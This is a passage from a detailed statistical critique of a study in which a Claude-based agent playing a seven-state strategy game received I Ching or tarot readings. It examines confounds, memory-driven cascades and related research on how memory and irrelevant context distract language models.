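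Chan instead tested whether the content of the reading predicted the order. Chan sorted the 64 hexagrams into four themes (advance, retreat, wait and cooperate) and cross-tabulated them with the four kinds of order in the table above, for 214 orders. A chi-squared test, which checks whether the counts differ from those expected if themes and orders were unrelated, found no association (p = 0.95). The measured association was weaker than chance alone usually produces in a table of that size. For tarot, Chan classified each three-card spread by its dominant posture, out of six, and also found no association in 299 orders (p = 0.69).

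These results make it unlikely that Han's agent obeyed the readings as simple commands. If it had held whenever the theme was "wait" and moved whenever the theme was "advance", 214 orders would have been more than enough to show it. But the lack of an association doesn't prove that the orders were independent of the readings. Taube (2021) warns against this inference in *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, since a non-significant result can mean that there were too few observations.

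Chan reports an odds ratio of 1.40 (p = 0.34) for "advance" hexagrams against all the others. If this compares moves with all other orders, and Han moved in 30% of its orders after the other hexagrams, it would have moved in 37.5% after an "advance" hexagram, a tilt toward the advice. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.8 for the odds ratio, which would correspond to a move rate between 23% and 55%. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, a slight tendency to go against the hexagram's advice, or a fairly strong tendency to follow it.

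The true interval is probably wider. Han drew one hexagram per round and then gave orders to all its armies, usually about two, so the independent observations are the hexagram draws, and there were far fewer than 214 of them.

There are also problems with the categories:

- "Retreat" and "advance" are different counsels, but an army carries out both by moving. An agent that pulled back after one hexagram and attacked after another would have two moves on its record, and the test would find no difference between them.
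- The themes are Chan's, and the agent may have read a hexagram differently. "Conflict" advises stopping halfway and also seeking counsel, so it could count as waiting or as cooperating. Every such mismatch weakens the measured association.
- The tarot instruction told the agent to let the card in the "Recommended Posture" position guide its orders, but the test used the dominant posture of the whole spread. Many spreads have none, such as Han's spread of retreat, hold and observe. If the six postures were equally common in the deck, more than half of all spreads would contain three different ones.

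The mismatch between Chan's themes and the agent's own readings may be worse in the six I Ching games with blank text, where the agent had to supply the meaning itself. Chan's first version concludes that the agent did not follow its own interpretations in those games either. The test can't show this because it used the fixed themes, not what the agent wrote. If Han's agent took Hexagram 18 as a reason to attack and then attacked, the test would count the hexagram and the move but not the interpretation that connected them.

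A researcher could classify the advice that the agent said it took from the hexagram each round and compare it with the agent's orders. The two would probably match most of the time, whether the agent followed the hexagram or chose its orders first and then interpreted the hexagram to suit them. To tell these cases apart, the researcher would have to change the hexagram while keeping the board the same.

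The association tests also compare readings only with others from the same deck, so they would miss an effect that every reading shared. Chan suggests that a tarot deck whose cards lean 58% towards defence has such an effect, gradually making the agent more defensive over 20 rounds, whichever cards come up each round. The second version presents this as a hypothesis. Testing it requires a comparison with games played on the same boards without tarot.

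### Forty positions without memory

Chan made that comparison in a memory-free test, which presented the agent with 40 board positions, each shown separately with the control prompt, an I Ching reading and a tarot spread. Each combination ran eight times, for a total of 960 calls to the model. Every call started without lessons from earlier games or a continuing exchange with the other states.

This design gives all three prompts the same positions. That removes the worst problem with the campaigns, where different prompts led to different boards and Tarot Han may have held more partly because it reached positions where holding made sense. Duffy and colleagues use a similar method, replaying one phase of a game between 30 and 120 times, and they estimate that this uses about an eightieth of the tokens needed to play as many full games.

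The noise floor of 0.294 comes from this test, as the average difference between runs with the same control prompt. Chan then compared the orders given under each oracle with those given under the control:

| Comparison | Order divergence | Above the floor | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control with control | 0.294 | – | – |
| I Ching with control | 0.329 | 0.035 | 0.60 |
| Tarot with control | 0.368 | 0.074 | 0.021 |

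Chance could easily explain the I Ching's small excess over the floor, but tarot's is harder to explain that way. Correcting for the two oracles tested doubles tarot's p-value to 0.042, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. So a tarot spread probably changes some of the agent's orders on a given board, but the change is small compared with the variation that was already there.

Chan's results do not establish that tarot affects the agent more than the I Ching does. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) lists it as an error to infer that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. The effects have to be compared directly, and Chan reports no such comparison. The gap between tarot and the I Ching is 0.039, about the same size as the gap between the I Ching and the control, which was far from significant. To explain the apparent difference,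 Chan speculates that a model trained mostly on Western text may respond more to a Western oracle, and proposes an interesting experiment with Chinese models that reason in Chinese.

Comparing with a floor also has a blind spot, at least if the divergence is an average over pairs of runs. Take again an agent that holds in 70% of control runs, so that two of those runs differ 42% of the time, and suppose that a tarot spread makes it hold every time. A control run and a tarot run then differ only 30% of the time. The tarot agent has changed a lot, and yet its divergence falls below the floor, because the agent has become more predictable in a direction that it already favoured. The remedy is to measure the disagreement among the tarot runs as well. If $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities of action $a$ under the two prompts, and $D$ is the chance that two runs differ, then

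$$2D_{pq} - D_{pp} - D_{qq} = \sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

In the example this is 0.60 − 0.42 − 0 = 0.18. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it can't be negative.

The simple comparison can miss a change such as the oracle making Han hold more, but Chan checked hold rates separately. A Friedman test, which ranks the three prompts within each position and checks whether one consistently ranks higher, found no detectable difference (p = 0.45).

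This null result is more informative than the ones about hexagram themes. Each prompt had 320 calls. If we count one hold-or-not decision per call and assume that an oracle affects all positions about equally, the margin of error on a difference in hold rates is at most about ±8 percentage points. A gap as large as the 17 points between tarot and the control in the campaigns would very likely have shown up, but a 5-point gap could easily have gone unnoticed. So on the same boards and without memory, tarot seems to have changed which orders Han's agent gave without making it much more cautious overall.

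The agent's reasoning grew by about a third with both tarot and the I Ching, but the I Ching had no detectable effect on its orders. Longer reasoning alone therefore doesn't seem to change the agent's choices much, at least on these boards. In the campaigns, too, the agent wrote the most when it had scrambled text to interpret, about twice as much as in the control games, but it played no better.

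Chan left the scrambled prompt out of this test. Including it could have shown whether tarot's small effect depends on the meaning of the cards or whether any odd passage would have the same effect if the agent were told to interpret it.

### What else differed between the prompts

The control prompt gives the agent reasonable strategic advice. Its three questions direct the agent to the main threat, to likely attackers and allies, and to the most valuable territory. An oracle prompt replaces these with questions about symbols, so Han may have played differently with an oracle partly because it no longer had the advice. No condition left Han without any prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an oracle from the effect of the control questions. The 44.3% hold rate also comes from an agent that had just read about threats to its survival, so it is a doubtful measure of the model's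 natural tendency.

The wording of the task also differs. Under both oracles the agent had to "state explicitly" its answers to three questions, but under the control it only had to "consider" them. An agent that must write out three answers will write more, whatever the questions are about. The growth in reasoning may therefore be due as much to this instruction as to the hexagrams.

The prompts also differ in length. Chan describes the control prompt as length-matched in the methods section, but the printed example is about 50 words long, compared with about 100 for the tarot example and 115 for the hexagram. Chan lists the lack of a control for prompt length as a limitation and proposes using a longer generic reflection. Zhang and colleagues found that random letters can shift a model's answers, so some of the effect might come from the additional text alone.

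The tarot readings also give more direct advice than the I Ching readings. Only the tarot cards carry posture labels, such as "hold", and the last question in the tarot prompt presumes that the recommended posture will guide the orders. Chan acknowledges that this difference may account for tarot's larger effect in the memory-free test. It would be the simplest explanation, since a model can understand "hold" without knowing either tradition. Adding posture labels to the hexagrams, or removing them from the cards, would be a fairly easy way to test this.

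The scrambled text kept much more meaning than Chan had intended. The program left the hexagram's number and English name in place by design, so the agent still read that it had received "Peace". It shuffled words by splitting the text at spaces, but Classical Chinese is written without spaces, so in many casts the Chinese judgment came through intact, and Claude reads Classical Chinese. Only the English commentary was reliably garbled. An agent in this condition could work out the hexagram's meaning from its name and Chinese text, and it may have written at such length because it was trying to reconcile these with the nonsense that followed. The condition therefore shows the effect of a partly corrupted oracle reading and gives little evidence about the effect of a meaningless one.

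Han's persona may be a confound, though Chan does not list it as one. The persona belongs to King Wen's school in every condition, including the control. If its text refers to the hexagrams, even the control agent had some of the I Ching in its context, which would make the I Ching's added effect look smaller. Such a persona could also make the agent take a hexagram more seriously than an ordinary agent would.

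### From "modulate" to "trigger"

Chan changed the paper's main claim between its first version, in May 2026, and its second, in June. In the first, *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Modulate LLM Risk Aversion in Multi-Agent Strategic Settings*, Chan argued that interpreting an oracle disrupts the agent's default caution, whatever the oracle's content. Chan cited three observations: Han's hold rates differed between prompts, the themes and postures did not predict its orders, and scrambled text produced distinct results. Chan added that each prompt's typical pattern already appeared in the first game of its campaign, when the memory was still empty, but there was only one campaign per prompt, so this is based on a single game for each.

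Ruling out the content of the reading does not show that interpretation is the cause, because the prompts also differed in length, in their questions and in the games that happened to follow. The memory-free test examined the claim directly by having the agent interpret oracles on fixed boards. The agent wrote more, but its caution did not measurably change.

In the second version, *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan withdraws the earlier reading. Chan now calls the effects "emergent", meaning that they need accumulated memory and seven interacting agents and do not come from the oracle changing each decision as it is made. The new version adds 20 games that separate the oracle in each round from reflection between games. Chan also describes the scrambled text as limiting the role of meaning without eliminating it.

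The revision fits the evidence better, but a null result doesn't fully support the word "emergent". The memory-free test removed the stored lessons, the other players and the game's history together, so it can't show which of them mattered. It could also have missed an effect of a few points per decision, which might add up over 20 rounds. Tarot did change the agent's orders in that test, so one of the two oracles probably has some direct effect.

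Chance differences between campaigns could also explain much of the gap in hold rates. A second tarot campaign would help distinguish between the two explanations. If tarot readings, combined with memory and the other players, reliably make Han cautious, it should again hold its ground for most of that campaign.

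## How memory and other players can turn a small change into a different game

In Chan's memory-free test, the oracles changed Han's orders slightly or not at all. In the campaigns, however, the most frequent winners mostly differed from one prompt to another. Chan's revised explanation is that the game amplifies small changes. Suppose a hexagram leads Han's agent to hold at Zheng instead of taking the empty supply centre at Luoyang. A neighbour takes Luoyang, uses its army there to support another, and goes on to win. All seven agents then write down what they think they learned, and they read those notes in the next game. The winner may repeat what worked, and the others may prepare for a threat that never arose in the campaign where Han took Luoyang, so the two campaigns could be very different by the tenth game.

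Sampling noise also changes Han's orders, as does noise in any of the other six agents, so this chain can start without a hexagram. If the game amplifies every small change, two campaigns with the same prompt should also end up with different winners, which makes the oracle's effect very hard to see.

### What the agents carry from game to game

Each of the seven agents has its own memory bank, which starts empty in each campaign. After a game, the agent stores records, each with a situation, a lesson and a confidence level. Before each later move, the software retrieves up to eight lessons for the agent to read, with at most two from any one past game. Memory should therefore matter least at the start of a campaign, because an agent has no lessons to read in its first game, at most two per move in its second, and can't get eight until its fifth.

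Under the I Ching prompt, Han reflects on each finished game in terms of hexagrams. In one lesson, marked "high" confidence, it recalls a game that opened with Hexagram 30, "Clinging Fire", and concludes that a small state must cling to terrain and not merely to promises, and should secure supply centres before it extends diplomatic commitments. This is reasonable advice for Han whichever hexagram it had drawn. But when Han later drew Hexagram 6, its context still held lessons about Hexagrams 14 and 30. A change in its play could therefore come from the new hexagram, the stored symbolism, or ordinary experience written in hexagram vocabulary.

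The other six agents never see an oracle. They see Han's orders and messages, and their own notes about earlier games. Chan looked for indirect effects of the oracle on these agents and found that they wrote an average of 197 characters of reasoning per order in the scrambled-text campaign, compared with 142 to 152 in the other three (p = 0.048 across the four). The kinds of orders they gave did not detectably change. Chan interprets the longer reasoning as a disturbance that spread through Han's visible behaviour. However, the campaign's boards and stored lessons differed from those of the others for many reasons, and these differences could also explain the longer reasoning.

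### Who won

The table shows the winners of the 41 main games.

| Prompt for Han | Yan | Qin | Qi | Chu | Zhao | Wei | Han | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (11 games) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I Ching (10) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tarot (10) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled text (10) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Chan tested these differences with a permutation test that reshuffled the prompt labels among the 41 games 100,000 times. The reshuffled groups differed at least as much as the real ones only about 0.13% of the time (p ≈ 0.0013). If the games were independent, this would be strong evidence that the four prompts did not all have the same distribution of winners.

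It is harder to tell which prompts differ from each other, because each group has only ten or eleven games spread over up to seven outcomes. Scrambled text differs from the control (p = 0.016) and from the I Ching (p = 0.029). The other four pairs, including scrambled text and tarot, have p-values above 0.11. Yan won 14 of the 31 games under the other three prompts, so those distributions overlap a good deal. Under scrambled text, Yan won only one game. Qi won five, compared with 2 of the 31 games under the other prompts. Neither p-value would stay below 0.05 after being multiplied by six, the usual correction for six pairs.

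The evidence linking tarot to Qin is weaker than it first looks. Qin won 5 of 10 tarot games and 2 of the 31 others (p = 0.006), but against the control games alone the p-value is 0.064. Chan corrected for testing four prompts but not for choosing the most successful state after seeing the results. Seven states and four prompts make 28 possible comparisons, and correcting for all of them would raise 0.006 to about 0.17. The same problem affects Qi's five wins under scrambled text, although that result holds up against the control games alone.

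Oddly, the campaign with the garbled oracle is the most distinctive. An account based on what the hexagrams mean would not predict this. Chan suggests that each prompt disturbs Han's reasoning in its own way. That could be right, but an explanation that allows any prompt to produce any winner is hard to distinguish from luck.

### One campaign for each prompt

All of these p-values are calculated as if the games were interchangeable, but the ten games of a campaign share a memory. A toy model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that Han's six rivals are equally strong and that a lottery decides each game. Each rival starts with one ticket, and whoever wins a game gets an extra ticket for all later games. This model is called a Pólya urn, and prompts have no effect in it.

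The extra tickets raise the share of campaigns in which some state wins at least five of ten games from 9% to 50%. Dominant winners like Qin and Qi would then be quite ordinary, and which state dominated would depend mostly on who won the first few games. The correlation between two games of the same campaign is 1/7 in this model, which gives a design effect of 2.3, so ten games carry about as much information as 4.4 independent ones. A test that treats them as ten independent games will find campaigns "different" far too often.

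Nobody knows how strong the reinforcement is in Chan's game. It could even be negative if the agents learn to gang up on the previous winner. That would make winners alternate, and the campaigns would look more alike than independent games do.

Testing whether a small change leads to a different game requires repeating the whole history. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) did this with a much simpler task, adapted from an experiment with human music listeners. Agents took turns choosing four of 48 newly generated songs by title, reading the lyrics, and deciding which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight separate worlds of 720 agents in which every agent saw how many recommendations each song had so far. They ran another eight in which the songs were also sorted by popularity, and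 one world of 1,440 agents who saw no counts.

When agents couldn't see the counts, two random halves of the population gave each song almost the same share of recommendations. Showing the counts made song popularity diverge across the eight worlds for every model tested, even though the worlds shared the same model, songs and procedure. The first 30 agents' recommendations usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the world without counts did. This was true of 12 models when the songs appeared in random order and of all 13 when they were sorted.

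If a researcher ran just one of these worlds with the titles in lower case and one with the titles in capitals, she would find different hits in the two. With 720 agents in each world, she could easily get a tiny p-value for the effect of capital letters. Chan's comparison of campaigns has the same structure.

Unlike a popular song, which attracts more support, a strong state attracts enemies. More capable models also drifted less in the song experiment. With the sorted lists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of three models that were slightly less unpredictable than the human listeners, so the larger Claude model that played Chan's game may be fairly steady too. Still, the counts increased drift in every model tested, including the best ones.

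Chan's earlier results show how much the choice of campaign matters. The p-value for the association between tarot and Qin's wins was 0.007 after six games, rose to 0.091 after ten games from several campaigns, and fell to 0.006 when Chan used ten games from a single campaign. Yan's share of wins in the control games rose from 36% to 64% when Chan replaced four games from mixed campaigns so that all eleven came from one campaign.

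Chan concludes that continuous memory strengthens the pattern typical of each prompt. That is possible, but continuous memory would strengthen an accidental pattern in the same way. The smaller p-value for the single-campaign data is poor evidence for the oracle, because dependence on history makes winners more concentrated and the test counts that concentration as an effect of the prompt.

The results of the I Ching campaign also changed over time. Yan won four of the first six games and Chu won the other two. Of the last four, Chu won two, Qi won one, and one had no winner. The "co-dominance" of Yan and Chu that Chan describes may be a period of success for Yan followed by a more mixed one. The blank hexagram texts described earlier were in the first six games, so the change could be due to the restored text, to accumulated lessons, or to chance in a very small sample.

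### Splitting the oracle in two

Chan added 20 games in the second version of the paper, running one campaign with only the hexagram in each round and another with only the hexagram reflection between games. Together with the control and the full I Ching treatment, which has both parts, these campaigns form a 2×2 factorial design that tests the two parts separately and together.

The clearest difference was in stalemates. The game engine declares a stalemate when no supply centre changes hands for three rounds in a row.

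| Games that ended in stalemate | No hexagram reflection between games | Hexagram reflection between games |
|---|---|---|
| No hexagram each round | 0 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Hexagram each round | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Either part of the treatment alone froze about half of the games, while the full treatment froze none. Games lasted an average of 19.6 rounds in the control campaign, 20.0 with the full treatment, and about 15.5 with either part alone.

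To measure how far the combination departs from the sum of its parts, Chan compared the effect of the per-round hexagram with reflection to its effect without reflection:

$$\left(\tfrac{0}{10} - \tfrac{6}{10}\right) - \left(\tfrac{5}{10} - \tfrac{0}{11}\right) = -0.6 - 0.5 = -1.10$$

A contrast of zero would mean that the two effects add up. They can't fully add up here, because 50% plus 60% is more than 100%, but even if all ten combined games had ended in stalemate, the contrast would have been only −0.10. Shuffling the labels of individual games gives p ≈ 0.00005 for the observed contrast, and Chan calls this the strongest statistical result in the dataset.

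The winners changed too. With only the per-round hexagram, Chu won three games, Yan won one, and six had no winner. With only the reflection, Qi won three, Yan won two, Chu and Wei won one each, and three had no winner. Qin won no games in either campaign. A stalemated game can still have a winner if one state is ahead.

Chan proposes that the hexagram in each round and the reflection complement each other. On this account, the hexagram makes Han play erratically, which pushes its neighbours to defend and freezes the board. The reflection alone fills Han's memory with symbolic lessons that nothing activates, so Han plays much like the control agent. When both are present, the reflection gives the disruption a direction. The claim about reflection alone doesn't fit the results very well, because if Han had played much like the control agent, its games should have ended much like the control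 games, none of which froze.

The more basic problem is that the factorial has only four campaigns, one per cell. Suppose that there are two types of campaign, and that in one type the agents learn early on, by chance, that holding their borders is safe. They store that lesson, all seven hold in the next game as well, and about half of the games freeze. If a coin toss decided each campaign's type, regardless of the prompt, a pattern as lopsided as Chan's, in which the two cells on one diagonal freeze and the other two don't, would come up one time in eight. The coin toss is hypothetical, and real campaigns may vary much less. But the p-value of 0.00005 only rules out chance differences between individual games, so it doesn't address chance differences between whole campaigns.

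Running a second campaign in each cell would be a fairly demanding test of whether chance explains the freezing. If both new single-part campaigns froze and neither of the others did, chance would start to look less plausible.

### Why Qin lost

Chan examined Qin more closely than any other state, tracing the games move by move to find out why it never won under the I Ching. In the first version, Chan proposed that Han's late support for other states had stabilised the centre of the map and blocked Qin's advance. This support was most frequent under the I Ching, where Qin won no games, and absent with tarot, where Qin won five.

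This did not match the game logs. Han's support was too rare to have stopped anyone. In the campaign with only the reflection, Han gave no such support, yet Qin still won nothing.

In the second version, Chan instead traces Qin's defeats to Chu, its large southern neighbour, whose armies entered Qin's home territory through the Three Gorges, the corridor between the two states. In the I Ching campaign that Chan examined most closely, Chu invaded in all ten games, with a median start between rounds 4 and 5. These invasions seemed to explain how the oracle had led to Qin's defeats, but it was unclear how the oracle could have influenced Chu, since Chu's prompt was the same in every condition and its agent never saw a hexagram.

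Memory and other players can probably turn a small change into a different game, but the evidence doesn't link that change to the I Ching. Across four I Ching campaigns, the share of games in which Chu invaded ranged from 40% to 100%. A game's position in its campaign predicted whether Chu would invade (p = 0.006), but the prompt did not when Chan compared games at the same position (p = 0.55). In the first ten games of a campaign, Chu invaded in 4 with the I Ching and 5 without it.

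Chu's agent probably learned the route. The map and the model stay the same throughout a campaign, so the stored lessons are the main thing that changes from earlier to later games. In the campaign examined closely, the apparent effect of the hexagrams seems to have come from how much the agents remembered. The range from 40% to 100% is also the best available indication of how much campaigns with the same prompt can differ, although some of that range may come from comparing campaigns at different depths.

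Chan proposes removing the link between Chu's centre at Ying and the Three Gorges and replaying the I Ching games. If Qin then won more often and Chu's invasions collapsed, this would confirm that the corridor caused Qin's losses, but not that Han's hexagrams had sent Chu's armies through it. Qin and Chu also compete for much of the same territory, so one tends to do badly when the other does well. Chan found this opposition under tarot too, so a strong Chu and a weak Qin are not specific to the I Ching.

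The failed explanation still supports half of Chan's revised claim, because memory seems to have greatly changed what an agent did in a game where its instructions stayed the same. No comparable evidence supports the other half, that a randomly drawn reading can set off such a change and steer it in a consistent direction.

### Memory and cooperation in simpler games

Chan cites research on simpler games to support the view that accumulated history matters more than each turn's prompt. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in pairs or threes for up to 500 rounds. They used four social dilemmas, games in which the group does best when players cooperate but each player can gain by defecting: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the Public Goods Game and the Trust Game. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see,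 from none to 80, and ran each setting three times with seven models.

Agents with no history mostly defected, and a short history usually made them cooperate. But when the history grew beyond a few rounds, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its Prisoner's Dilemma choices with two past rounds in context and in 20.6% with 80. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate in the Trust Game fell from 51.2% to 9.5%. Some of these declines were slight, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 37.8% to 34.8% in the Trust Game. In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed high, mostly above 95%, with either two rounds or 80 in context.

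Longer histories also made identical runs diverge. In the Public Goods Game, Llama-4-Scout's standard deviation across three runs was 0.2 points when it saw two past rounds and 24.0 when it saw 80. In the Traveler's Dilemma with 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation with a standard deviation of 46.6. This is only possible if one run had high cooperation and the other two had very little, although all three had the same prompt. A single run could therefore have made the model look either cooperative or selfish.

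Changing one agent's memory affected its partners too. When an agent that saw 80 rounds played the Trust Game with one that saw two rounds, the pair cooperated less than a pair of short-memory agents did. With Llama-4-Scout, the long-memory agent cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner. Replacing short-memory agents with long-memory ones in a group of three also lowered the whole group's payoff. These results are the closest parallel to Chan's idea that a change in Han can alter the results of states that never saw the oracle.

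The effect came from the memory's content, not just its length. Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the Trust Game prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the models, because an agent has good reason to expect more cooperation after reading a long record of it, and to be careful after reading a long record of betrayal.

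Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but cooperated only 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first. The experimenters chose the game in which each model did worst for this comparison, so the typical effect is smaller. In their reasoning, the models often listed past defections, which may make retaliation easier to justify. An agent like Han's, which has to reason at length every round with old lessons in its context, might also give those lessons more weight.

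Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. At 80 rounds, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 points, depending on the game. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so some of the increase may have come from the model learning to cooperate rather than learning to think further ahead.

These memories are exact records of what the current opponent did in a game still in progress, which makes them highly relevant evidence, whereas Han's memories are its own conclusions from finished games. None of the seven models was a Claude model, so it is unknown whether Claude Opus 4.6 would lose its cooperation, as some of them did, or keep it. Chan acknowledges this and considers replication with other models the most useful next step.

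### When reading changes later choices

Accumulated text can also affect choices outside games. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models before and after tasks that filled their context. In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question, or one tried to persuade the other, over about ten rounds. In others, a model read political writings of up to 80,000 words or researched them on the web, then answered questions on issues such as gun control. The researchers recorded the models' stated beliefs and had them choose actions that implied a position, such as selecting a tool.

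The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Beliefs: debate | Beliefs: reading | Beliefs: research | Actions: debate | Actions: reading | Actions: research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 40.6 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 40.0 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.0 | 9.5 | – | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2 | 10.8 | – | 23.3 | 24.7 |
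| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 17.8 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Any answer that differs from the first one counts as a shift here, so the shift rates include sampling noise. For GPT-5's political beliefs, the noise must be small, because only 1.7% of its answers changed after research. The 13.5% that changed after reading is therefore probably a real effect. Its actions, however, changed about equally often after reading (10.1%) and after research (9.9%), and the other models show much the same pattern. One would expect this if a good part of the change in actions were noise, either from the model or from the second model that judged which position each action implied.

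Most of this text, unlike a hexagram, was about the questions the models had to answer. To test how much that mattered, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences in the reading material that were closest in meaning to each political question. With the conservative texts selected for this test, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time when the material was intact and 83% to 90% of the time without those sentences. So the general outlook of a long text may influence a model even where the text doesn't address the question. However, the similarity measure can miss relevant arguments, and a whole book of political thought contains more than 200 sentences that bear on gun control or abortion in some way.

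For Han, this suggests that a memory full of lessons that use hexagram imagery could influence play separately from the hexagram drawn in the current round. Chan proposes testing this by removing Han's stored lessons while leaving the oracle in place. A variant closer to the experiment of Liu and colleagues would keep the lessons but rewrite them without the symbolism, so that "cling to terrain" became "hold defensible territory". If Han and its rivals played the same way with both versions, over several campaigns of each, the symbolism in the lessons would not be driving the effect.

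## Irrelevant facts and filler as distractors

There is no answer key for Han's position, so when a hexagram changes the agent's orders, it is hard to say whether the new orders are worse. Arithmetic problems don't have this difficulty, which is why much of the research on irrelevant text uses them. A researcher adds text that leaves the correct answer unchanged and checks whether the model still finds it. Distraction occurs when the added text changes the model's answers by more than sampling noise would. For a question $q$ and an added text $d$,

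$$\text{correct}(q, d) = \text{correct}(q) \quad\text{but}\quad P(\text{answer} \mid q, d) \neq P(\text{answer} \mid q)$$

The change can go in either direction, although most experimenters look only for losses.

### Degrees of irrelevance

Suppose a problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, that Claire will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's current age, which is 24. A sentence about a stranger's shoe size is unrelated to the problem's topic. A remark that Claire's birthday is in May is on topic but gives a solver nothing to calculate with. The statement that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago seems necessary to the solution, so a solver has to notice that no step uses it.

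Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Llama See, Llama Do* that the word "irrelevant" covers too many kinds of distractor. If a model is asked which continent Greece is on, "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia" and "Greece is in Asia" all fail to give the correct answer, but they are unlikely to affect the model equally.

An oracle reading contains no more information about the board than the shoe size does about Jessica, but its form is close to that of a missing premise. Han's tarot spread began with a card about "recovery from betrayal", which suits a game of broken alliances. The next card was in the position "Hidden Influence", and the MANDATE in Chan's prompt asked which hidden influence the agent might be overlooking, implying that there was one. Without the MANDATE, the same cards would look more like ordinary text on a related topic.

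Presenting filler as useful may make it more harmful. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) gave models arithmetic problems, told them that some context "you may find useful" came next, and then filled up to 90% of the context window with encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 62.5 percentage points, while that of the reasoning model o1-preview fell by only 3.6, or two problems out of 56. Adding a few sentences of related but unneeded detail instead did not lower GPT-4o's accuracy.

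The unrelated documents were far longer than the related text, so the results don't show that unrelated text does more damage. Every version of the experiment also included the word "useful", so it can't show how much that framing mattered. Chatziveroglou and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, in which one clause that only seemed relevant lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

### Extra sentences in arithmetic problems

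*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) started much of the research on this kind of distraction in LLMs. It introduced GSM-IC, a benchmark made by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 grade-school math problems. The added sentences varied in whether they were on topic, whether they mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and whether they contained a number similar in size to those in the problem or very different. The combinations produced 58,052 problems, of which the study used 4,000.

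With a worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from 2022, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Topic mattered most:

| Added sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Off the topic | 80.7% |
| On the topic | 63.1% |
| No overlap with names in the problem | 76.6% |
| Overlap with names in the problem | 68.3% |
| Number of very different size | 74.6% |
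| Number of similar size | 70.2% |

Part of the fall from 95% probably comes from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, and the same prompt solved 60.3% of the larger set they drew from. A model that gets a problem right partly by luck may fail after even a harmless edit. The comparison between on-topic and off-topic sentences avoids this objection because the problems in both groups were edited.

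In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. An irrelevant sentence added to the problem says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. Under one prompting method, the model used the ten months in its calculation and answered $960. Under another, it didn't use the ten months but still wrongly answered $96, which suggests that a distractor can cause an error even when its numbers don't enter the calculation.

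Shi and colleagues then told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions". Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, and the model solved 15 of 100 problems regardless of which sentence was added, up from 6. Han's MANDATE gives the opposite instruction, so a hexagram would probably have more influence with it than without it. A condition with a reading but no MANDATE would have tested this, but Chan did not include one.

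Sampling helped more than the instruction did. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers per problem and took the most common one, accuracy rose to 88.1%. The correct answer was among the 20 for 99.7% of the problems, so the distractors had made it less likely but had almost never eliminated it. An agent that acts on its first sample doesn't get the benefit of comparing several answers.

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled the number of distractors and the length of the reasoning separately. Each problem in their benchmark, GSM-DC, starts as a graph whose nodes are quantities, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. One path through the graph leads to the answer. The software adds quantities off that path and turns the whole graph into sentences, so every distractor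 looks like a premise. They tested six models on problems with two to five reasoning steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems per setting.

On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. The standard error of Grok's 24-point drop is about 6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Step accuracy is a very strict measure, because a solution fails if it contains even one wrong equation or uses a quantity before defining it. GPT-4.1 failed 74% of the problems by this measure even with a single distractor, probably more because of the required format than the arithmetic. Final answers held up better, perhaps in part because the problems use arithmetic modulo 5, so a guess among the five possible answers is right a fifth of the time.

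Yang and colleagues also report that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractors *m*:

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta}$$

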